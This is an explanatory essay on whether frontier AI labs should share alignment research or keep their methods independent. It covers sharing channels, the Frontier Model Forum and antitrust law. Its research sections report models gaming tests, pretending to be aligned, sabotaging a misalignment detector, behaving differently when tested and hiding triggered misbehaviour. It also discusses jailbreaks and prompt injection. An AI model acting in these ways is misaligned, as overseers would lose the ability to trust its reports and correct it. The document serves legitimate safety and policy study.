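# Sharing safety research between AI labs versus keeping their approaches independent

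## What AI labs can share about safety, and what makes them independent

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, staff and investors, but they all face the same unsolved technical problem of making a very capable model do what people intend. Researchers and companies disagree about how much the labs should tell each other about their work on it. A lab that learns of a competitor's results can copy what works and avoid repeating mistakes. But if every lab copies the same method, a flaw in it will affect all their models at once.

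Work on this problem is called alignment research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment researchers look for ways to give a model that propensity and to check whether the model has it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, state that alignment is not solved. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. One of the recent incidents they mention happened during the institute's testing.

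### The main methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. People rate or compare answers, and the lab fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The lab then trains the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) call RLHF a default ingredient in many language-model pipelines. RLHF depends on the raters recognising good work and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully.

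Training on written principles replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI model. People write a "constitution", a set of rules for good behaviour, and the AI model uses it to judge another model's answers. This could provide more feedback than people could, and on harder tasks. It has worked even when both models started as copies of the same one, which is convenient but somewhat worrying, since two copies may well have the same blind spots.

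Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity rather than its outputs. In one branch, representation engineering, researchers present a model with material about a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of internal activity associated with it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern to change the model's behaviour. The technique may fail if no stable internal pattern underlies the relevant behaviour.

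Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or a second model can check this chain of thought for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit a flaw in their training rewards or manipulate data to reach a result, their chain of thought often describes this openly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must hold for this monitoring to work, including that the written reasoning exists and that the model needs it for complex problems. If a model reasoned in internal numbers instead of words, there would be no written reasoning to check.

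Finally, evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Without them, a lab could hardly tell whether its training had worked, but they do not make a model safer by themselves. Their weakness is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

### Four kinds of material

When people speak of "sharing safety research" they may mean any of four things, and the differences matter a good deal for the argument.

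Threat information concerns outsiders who try to misuse or attack a model. A typical example is a newly found jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) as examples of what the Forum's member companies share with each other. A lab that receives such a warning can usually fix the weakness without changing its whole approach to training.

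AI labs can share safety evidence, tests and alignment methods. Suppose a lab discovers that its coding model sometimes edits the tests that check its work, so that faulty code passes. If the lab told its competitors that this happened, how often, and in what circumstances, it would be sharing safety evidence, which consists of results, failures and incidents that show how a model or method behaves. If it gave them the programming tasks that exposed the problem, along with the software that runs and scores them, it would be sharing a test. If it explained the change in training that made the behaviour rarer, it would be sharing an alignment method.

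A lab can share evidence of an unsafe behaviour, a test for it, or a method for fixing it. A competitor that receives only the evidence knows where to look and can still develop its own remedy. If it uses the same test, both labs may miss a variant of the behaviour that the test does not cover. If it receives the method, it has a reason to stop searching for a remedy of its own.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also treats the disclosure of incidents and near-misses and the exchange of alignment methods, evaluation metrics and best practices as separate forms of collaboration. He recommends the exchange because it speeds the adoption of effective techniques and raises the minimum level of safety across the industry, so the purpose of sharing methods is for every lab to adopt them. He sees a different benefit in joint testing, which helps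 labs avoid blind spots unique to one of them.

The categories overlap in practice. A full account of why a method failed will usually describe the method, and a good test reveals some of what its designers were worried about.

### The channels

Anyone, including attackers, can read papers and blog posts, and a lab cannot take them back once they are published. Industry bodies share material only with their members. The established one is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit with six large developers as members. A second may follow. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by those three companies to form their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

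Labs also work with each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly ran a pilot alignment evaluation exercise in 2025. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Felstead expects direct cooperation to go deeper than anything a convening body can arrange, because two labs can make binding commitments and exchange expertise hands-on. His main concern is that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, may deter labs. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver.

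Outside evaluators who test models from several companies connect labs that may never speak to each other. They can notice the same weakness in more than one company's models and publish the pattern without giving away anyone's training recipe. In a finding of this general kind, Taylor and colleagues report from AISI's pre-release testing of frontier models that many of the properties that make an AI system possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

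Researchers also carry knowledge between labs when they change employers. Felstead describes labs attracting talent with ever-larger pay packages, and cites a report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple for more than $200 million. Even without taking any documents, a researcher who moves can bring a sense of which methods work, which failed in unpublished work, and what is worth trying next. No agreement between the companies sets the scope of that transfer. It probably spreads methods at least as well as evidence, since the new employer is paying for know-how.

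### Three meanings of "independent"

The same word covers three different relations between labs:

- Separation: the labs work without knowledge of each other's work.
- Method diversity: the labs use methods that differ in kind, whether or not they communicate.
- Failing under different conditions: the circumstances that defeat one lab's method leave the other lab's method intact.

Keeping labs separate does not ensure that they use different methods, and contact between them can make their methods differ. Suppose two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, have never communicated. Each has a chatbot that flatters its users, and each has a deadline. Both choose RLHF because it is well known, costs only a moderate amount and fits onto the training they already do. Now suppose instead that their safety teams meet every week. Birch learns that Alder is two years ahead on RLHF, sees little point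 in repeating the work, and assigns its own people to interpretability, which is a different kind of method.

Two or more labs can use different safety methods and still have a common failure, in which their methods fail under the same condition. Suppose that human ratings at one lab, Alder, and internal checks at another, Birch, both slow down each release. When a rival starts winning customers with a faster product, Alder cuts the ratings short and Birch switches the checks off. Dung and Mai call this kind of disadvantage a "safety tax", and they count a low willingness or ability to bear it as a failure mode of alignment techniques. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes affect only a narrow family of techniques, but this one can affect techniques that have almost nothing in common technically.

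How much this matters is clearest in the theory of defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. Bengio and colleagues define it as multiple layers of "independent" safeguards, and the independence that counts there is the kind that concerns failure. Dung and Mai give the arithmetic. Suppose that safety rests on a single technique with a 0.01 probability of failing. Replace it with ten worse techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are statistically independent, the probability of harm is

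0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If the ten techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is 0.1. The ten together are then no better than any one of them, and ten times worse than the single technique they replaced.

Real techniques fall somewhere between these extremes. Dung and Mai concede that the question is inherently uncertain, since it depends on how techniques would behave in new circumstances. This is a problem for anyone who wants labs to be independent. A company can keep its work separate by not sharing it, and an outsider with enough access can see whether two methods differ in kind, but it may not become clear whether the methods fail under different conditions until one of them fails.

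The arithmetic also applies to safeguards stacked around one system, not to two labs with separate models. Birch's interpretability work does nothing to protect the users of Alder's chatbot unless Alder adopts it or Birch's model can somehow contain the damage that Alder's does. So multiplying probabilities is not enough to make the case for variety across an industry.

### The dispute

When labs share a good alignment method, each lab that adopts it is safer against the problems the method handles, but all of them are exposed to any serious flaw in it that nobody has found. If the lab that developed the method keeps it private, the labs avoid this shared risk, but some will go on using something worse and may repeat failures that a competitor already understands. Felstead, who argues for collaboration, says this would not make the labs' products alike, because they would still compete while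 taking a joint approach to building in safety. That would not do much to reassure someone who fears a common failure, because their concern is the joint approach to safety.

There are four views on whether AI labs should share safety research. Advocates of open publication want it to be available to everyone, so that outsiders can check it and developers without large safety teams can use it. Others would share it only within the industry, because they think some findings help attackers and the companies with frontier models are best placed to act on them. A third view is that labs should keep their methods different, even if that means some duplicated effort and some inferior methods, so that no single flaw affects every model. The fourth is that labs should keep the work secret, partly because a safety method can also be a commercial asset. Dung and Mai note, for example, that RLHF makes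 a raw model more usable as well as steering it away from harm. A lab that explains how to do RLHF well is therefore also explaining how to build a better product.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for sharing is stronger if one lab's failure is enough for a catastrophe, because the weakest lab then needs help most urgently, than if the main danger is that all labs fail together. The labs may also already use the same methods, tests or assumptions, which would leave less variety to protect. The case for separation depends on teams that work apart making different mistakes, and it would be stronger if researchers who communicate less found better answers. It also matters in practice whether labs can share evidence of what fails without sharing their methods. If they can, a lab could warn its competitors and still leave them to find their own remedies.

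## The case for publishing safety research openly

The main argument for publishing safety research openly is that other labs can use a result with much less work than it took to produce. When a lab finds a change in training that makes its models less deceptive, others can make the same change without repeating the failed experiments that came before it, and the first lab's models stay just as safe. Supporters also argue that outsiders can check published results, and that developers with small safety teams gain the most because they probably would not have found those results themselves.

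Some published findings take very little effort to apply. Anthropic has reported that, around the time of Claude 4, nearly all its training against harmful behaviour used chats in which the model had no tools (outside software it could operate). Its researchers then added descriptions of tools to those chats and varied the accompanying instructions, but didn't change the users' requests. Although the tools were no help with those requests, the model became substantially less likely to misbehave when it worked as an agent. A developer with two or three safety researchers could try the same thing, but might never have thought of it without the published account.

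Publishing a safety method spares other labs the work of discovering it, but they still need the resources to run it. Because of the safety tax, labs are more likely to keep using a method that takes few resources to run. Publication therefore helps most with methods that are hard to discover but easy to use.

Labs also publish tools and test material. Anthropic released Petri, a program that puts a model through long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and then scores the transcripts. UK AISI built on it to create a more realistic test that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Anthropic also trained Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable Meta model, to pursue a hidden objective, and released the result along with the training data. Researchers call such a deliberately flawed model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. Anthropic said it released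 the model because research on auditing "would benefit from having more model organisms publicly available".

### Areas of mutual interest

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all attending in a personal capacity. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others first drafted. It contains perhaps the best-known statement of the case for sharing. It describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". It argues that certain safety advances "offer minimal competitive edge while serving a common interest", and compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but collaborate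 on safety information and standards. The reason it gives for collaborating is that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur".

Participants at a second meeting in Singapore, in May 2026, kept the comparison but defined areas of mutual interest more cautiously, as those in which developers run little risk by collaborating. Low risk alone does not give a lab a reason to share its research. The participants also made an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

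The aircraft comparison supports some kinds of sharing better than others. Boeing can warn Airbus about a faulty sensor without giving it the design of a wing. The Consensus describes the two companies as exchanging information and standards, which correspond to safety evidence and tests in AI. The examples it names are similar: risk thresholds (agreed levels of danger at which a developer must act), risk evaluations, risk-management standards and certain ways of verifying a system. None of them is an alignment method, although the document says it leaves some examples unmarked. Someone who wants labs to publish their training methods needs a further argument, and the best one available is probably a case where open publication of methods visibly worked.

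### How research on emergent misalignment built up

In 2025 Jan Betley, of the research group Truthful AI, and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

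The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the user's requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That model seemed to stay well behaved. They reasoned that an assistant who writes insecure code on request need not be malicious, but one who adds it unasked probably is.

Within months, researchers at OpenAI reproduced the finding and showed that it did not depend on code (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, trained models on wrong answers, and scored the models on 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

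They then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, 2.1 million in this case. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen, and strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on insecure code strengthens the kind of character who would write it.

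The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, so a lab could use the feature's activity as an early warning. The misalignment also looked easy to repair, since further training on 120 examples of correct code cut the misalignment score to 0.1%.

Outsiders could not check the internal work on GPT-4o directly, because OpenAI does not release that model. But in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn found similar features in four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains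 and domination.

Meanwhile, Betley's teaching example had suggested a remedy. In October 2025 two groups published it in separate papers, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025; Tan and colleagues, 2025). If a lab's training data contains programs that pass their tests by cheating, the lab adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for cheating, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". It leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Because the prompt already asks for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a habit.

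The two groups had worked on the idea separately. According to their joint announcement, also called *Inoculation prompting*, they learned of each other's work too late for a merger to make sense, so they coordinated the name and release date instead. Open publication did not prevent the duplicated work because neither group had published anything before both had nearly finished.

Anthropic's study of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing what the task was meant to require, followed in late 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about cheating and then trained it in real programming environments of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend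 to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

RLHF only partly fixed the model's wider misbehaviour, since it behaved well in chats but still behaved badly in programming work. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model that cheating is allowed, worked better and sharply reduced the misbehaviour, while prompts that strictly forbade cheating made it worse. Anthropic says it already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that it fails to catch.

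### What outsiders found when they checked

Once the study was public, other researchers tried to reproduce it, with mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at AISI on models that anyone can download, and released their code. They saw no measurable benefit from inoculation. A reader pointed out that the prompt inviting the model to cheat was associated with the highest average misalignment. The reply under the post was that low rates and wide error bars "make it hard to say much" about that part of the experiment.

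Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success. Working with Redwood Research, a non-profit, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned. Those trained with one also learned to cheat, but behaved about as well as models that never had.

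Jose and Stastny then tried first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, instead of changing the prompts. When questioned, the model appeared to believe this, even under challenge. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had received no remedy. A lab that tried this privately and tested only the model's stated beliefs might well have thought it worked. Publishing the failure spares other labs the expense of repeating the experiment, and possibly the same mistake.

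The most worrying result is in *Conditional misalignment*, where Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several published remedies and found that they can hide the problem. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. Betley's own teaching example had this flaw. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing material for a class.

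OpenAI's repair worked somewhat better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o looked aligned on ordinary questions. Asking it to format its answers as code made misaligned answers about ten times as frequent, but they were still rare, at 0.41%.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In an experiment meant to resemble Anthropic's training more closely, GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, but never under a harmless prompt with similar wording. In other experiments, even innocent instructions triggered the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using if developers do not treat a clean test result as proof. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attributes part of the problem to attaching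 one prompt to every training example, and proposes a more selective version.

Within about six months of the inoculation papers' publication, researchers outside Anthropic had found a weakness in a method that the company was already using on its products. This is strong evidence that outside checking is valuable, because only Anthropic's staff could have found the weakness if the company had kept the method to itself. However, Dubiński and colleagues had to use small datasets and a simpler form of training, since nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its production training. Their results give a reason to look for hidden triggers in Claude, but don't show whether it has any.

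Knowledge of the problem clearly passed from one lab to another, but there is less evidence that publication led other labs to adopt the remedy. No frontier lab except Anthropic appears to have said publicly that it uses inoculation prompting, though a lab could use it without saying so. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues took a different approach, roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment. They rewarded a model for good traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. Reward hacking continues, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists attempts to cheat during the year by models from more than one developer.

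### Who pays for research that everyone can use

Open publication also has a funding problem. Suppose a research project costs $10 million, and publishing its results would reduce expected losses from accidents by $4 million at each of five labs. The project would be worth $20 million to the industry. But a lab that paid for it alone would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, so each lab has a reason to wait for another to do it.

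Economists would call a published safety result a public good, because one lab's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others, and labs that didn't pay for it can still use it. If a project costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* labs, a lab acting alone will fund it only when *b* is greater than *c*, but the industry gains whenever *nb* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *b* and *nb*, the project is worth doing, but no lab has a commercial reason to do it. Each lab therefore invests less in safety than would be best for all of them together.

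Secrecy would not help in this example, because the result would still be worth only $4 million to the lab that paid for it. Secrecy could help if being safer than its rivals won the lab customers. Suppose this advantage were worth another $7 million while the method stayed private. The project would then bring in $11 million and cost $10 million, so the lab would go ahead only if it did not have to publish. A rule that forced it to publish might mean that the method was never developed and other labs had nothing to copy.

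How much a lab loses by publishing its safety research depends on whether customers can tell which lab is safer. Customers can easily compare what models can do, since someone whose problem ChatGPT fails to solve can give it to Claude a minute later. Safety is harder to compare because serious failures are rare, and a company cannot easily show that its own model would not have failed in the same way. A customer who reads that a chatbot tried to blackmail someone may become warier of all chatbots. If customers usually react this way, labs lose little by publishing their safety research, but they also gain little by funding it. They would then probably share it quite freely and spend too little on it.

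Publication cannot correct the underfunding of safety research. Governments could pay for the research, or the labs could share the cost. In the example, $2 million from each would leave every lab better off. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for faster investment in safety research to keep up with commercially driven growth in AI capabilities. More funding may not be enough either. The participants at the 2026 meeting judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

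### Whether safety research gives a competitive edge

The claim that safety advances bring little competitive edge is weakest for alignment methods. RLHF is the obvious counterexample, since it makes models both safer and more useful. Work on refusals is another, because customers quickly notice when one model turns down a harmless request that another will answer. A lab that teaches its model to refuse only what it should has a better product and can easily demonstrate the improvement.

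Security research can also help sell a lab's products. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to search for attacks on its other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest late-stage training runs. It uses GPT-Red in training its products, and reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions meant to hijack it. Businesses that want an AI agent to read their email have good reason to care about such failures.

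Inoculation prompting also has commercial value, because customers want coding models that write working programs rather than fool the tests. In the discussion under the joint announcement, a researcher on the Wichers paper described training a small model on data in which half the solutions cheated. With inoculation, the model ended up better at coding than before this training.

The claim is stronger for safety evidence, because hearing that a rival's coding model edits its own tests does not give a lab a better product. The lab that announces the problem may be embarrassed, but that is a different harm from giving away an advantage.

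Commercial value does not always stop a lab from publishing. Anthropic staff helped write the Wichers paper, and the team released its code with it. But we can't conclude much from published methods, because they are the ones labs were willing to release.

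## The case for sharing inside the industry

Publishing a safety finding can sometimes help attackers, which gives labs a better reason than profit to keep it off the internet. Suppose a lab called Alder discovers a wording that makes its chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and the same wording works on the chatbot of another lab, Birch. If Alder posts the wording online, anyone can try it on every chatbot that afternoon, while some developers may need weeks to block it. If Alder tells nobody, it can protect its own chatbot, but Birch's stays vulnerable to anyone else who finds the wording. The public is safest if Alder warns Birch privately.

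Computer security researchers have long made it their usual practice to tell a company about a flaw in its program and to publish only once the company has had time to fix it. A similar practice in AI is more complicated because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the lab that finds it has to warn its own competitors.

A closed group can also promise to limit what its members do with shared information, which someone publishing a blog post can't. In its May 2026 brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum argues that companies soon stop sharing if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. Members also receive each other's findings, which gives them a more selfish reason to take part than publication does. This eases the funding problem of open publication but doesn't remove it, because members of a voluntary scheme can still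 take more than they give.

The Forum thinks private channels suit near misses and early warning signs particularly well. It distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body after an event that meets a legal definition. Many useful warnings don't meet one. The Forum also recommends that governments design their rules so that telling other labs about a problem does not create a duty to report it. Labs would probably be more candid under such rules, though six companies might then know about a problem without any regulator knowing.

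The drawback of sharing privately is that outsiders could not check a method as they checked inoculation prompting. The argument for keeping research from the public is therefore strongest for jailbreaks and details of dangerous capabilities, where attackers gain a lot from publication. It is much weaker for most training methods, which are of little use to someone who only wants to misuse a finished model.

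### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum's three mandates are to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks, develop best practices for the industry, and advance the science of AI safety. Its members also support an AI Safety Fund that pays for independent research.

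The six members do not include every company with a very capable model; xAI, for instance, is not a member. If a jailbreak worked on all the leading chatbots, some of their developers would therefore hear about it through the Forum, while others would hear only by luck or if someone contacted them separately.

For its first year and a half, the Forum mainly published guidance. It also ran some trial briefings to help researchers at one company alert their counterparts at others. One followed Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, and others concerned OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. In these cases the company had already decided to publish, and the Forum's role was to make sure the right people at the other labs heard about it.

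### The March 2025 agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to exchange information that they do not necessarily publish. The Forum had spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers working out what it should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, which may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model go wrong), data poisoning and other attempts to get around safeguards.
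- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on the identity of a likely attacker, a route of attack, or technical traces that an intruder leaves behind.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

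The Forum deliberately kept the agreement's scope narrow. It reasons that focusing on a few well-defined risks lets it bring together the teams that work on them, and spares those teams many reports they can't use. The agreement addresses dangers to national security and public safety, especially weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

Members may use what they learn only for nine purposes listed by the Forum, including detecting threats, planning for incidents, building evaluations, improving safeguards and doing safety research. If Alder reports that its new model is alarmingly good at chemistry, Birch may use the report to design a test for its own model, but not to build a better chemistry product. Such a rule must be hard to police, because Birch's staff can't forget what they have read, but it at least gives Alder grounds for complaint.

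In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the scheme's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum said this had supported their efforts to make models safer, and that its legal and technical arrangements had protected confidentiality and intellectual property and kept the exchange within antitrust law. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchanged or how quickly anyone acted on them.

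The Forum plans to extend the exchange beyond its members, starting with a voluntary pilot for other frontier AI companies, and is looking at channels to governments. In May it still described both as future work. Widening the group would protect more models, but a dangerous finding could also leak from any new participant.

### How far the agreement covers alignment methods

None of the three categories mentions alignment methods. The agreement mostly concerns outsiders who attack or misuse a model, and is closest to threat information among the kinds of material labs can share.

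Every example the Forum gives in the first category involves somebody attacking the model, but a lab could argue that the category also covers reports of a coding model editing the tests meant to check its work, since that flaw compromises the model's "intended functionality". Model autonomy, in the third category, is closer to alignment researchers' concerns, because a model that can act for long periods without help could do more damage if it pursued the wrong goals. Still, a report that a model can do this is safety evidence, and doesn't include the training that would make the model behave.

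The permitted uses include training. A member may use shared information for "safety-specific model development practices", such as generating artificial examples and fine-tuning a model on them to close a known gap. But this covers only what the recipient does with the information. If Alder sends Birch a jailbreak, Birch might write 10,000 examples of a chatbot refusing it and train on those, even though Alder sent no method. Both labs may well still end up with similar remedies, because fine-tuning on refusals is the obvious thing to try.

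"Enhanced safety protocols" comes closest to describing a method, but it could equally mean a training procedure, the settings of a filter, or a rule about who approves a release. Felstead said in 2025 that the Forum had made very few details of its sharing public, and later updates have done little to change that.

The Forum's published work has a similar emphasis. Most of the 18 issue briefs it had listed by the end of July 2026 concern evaluations, biology, cyberattacks or security. Judging by the titles, only one is mainly about a technique for keeping a model's own behaviour in check, and it covers whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought.

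So labs do not seem to be sharing their alignment methods through the Forum, and the current agreement gives little reason to worry that they will all adopt the same one. The concern applies more to tests, because the Forum has used the exchange to produce evaluation datasets and guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that a student or a terrorist might equally make. This guidance is useful, since six companies will probably judge such requests better together than one would alone. But if all six use the same list of forbidden questions about viruses, all their models may answer a dangerous question that the list omits.

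### Antitrust law

Rival companies that talk to each other about their products also risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

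The antitrust risk depends on what the labs exchange. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak does little to reduce competition between them. Congress has already exempted similar exchanges from antitrust law through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows companies to share signs of cyberattacks and defences against them. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers relevant safety research shared between labs, but doesn't think labs should have to rely on it.

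Joint research on alignment methods probably falls under the rule of reason. A second statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that treatment for qualifying joint research and limits damages. Someone who proves a $10 million loss in an antitrust case can normally recover $30 million, but only $10 million from a joint venture that the act protects.

Labs take a greater risk if their conversations reveal commercial plans. For example, two labs would have to disclose what they were about to sell if they tested each other's models before release. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already public, and Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

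Agreements to stop development are the hardest case. Under one proposal, a lab whose model failed a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would pause that line of development until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure, but it resembles a classic antitrust offence, in which competitors agree to produce less. The research statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem, since the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that gets close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI might be able to stop on its own, but assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which begins to look like an agreement.

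The same difficulty could affect people who want labs to use different methods. If Alder and Birch agreed that one would work only on human feedback and the other only on interpretability, they would increase the variety of methods in the industry, but an enforcer might see two competitors dividing up a field.

Felstead mainly argues that uncertainty about antitrust law deters labs even from cooperation that courts would allow. Until December 2024, labs could consult official guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, then withdrew the guidelines as out of date. Anthropic had already asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits.

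Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could write an exemption for information about frontier AI risks, modeled on the cybersecurity act, or amend the research statute to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, limited in time and open to review. The agencies could issue new guidelines without waiting for Congress. Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a particular plan in advance.

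Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would protect labs when they share threat information. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

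AI companies have also sought something much broader, an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down development together. They approached both Congress and federal regulators about it, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for the exemption and more safety rules at once. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, and in March Felstead had hoped that the commission might be ready to write new ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse".

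Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but few want an exemption either. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them how the law should treat an agreement between AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be enough. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

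In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to accept that as a defence. Labs that agreed to delay their models would face the same objection, however good their reasons. A lab that only told its rivals about a dangerous flaw would not need the defence, because it would not have agreed to compete less.

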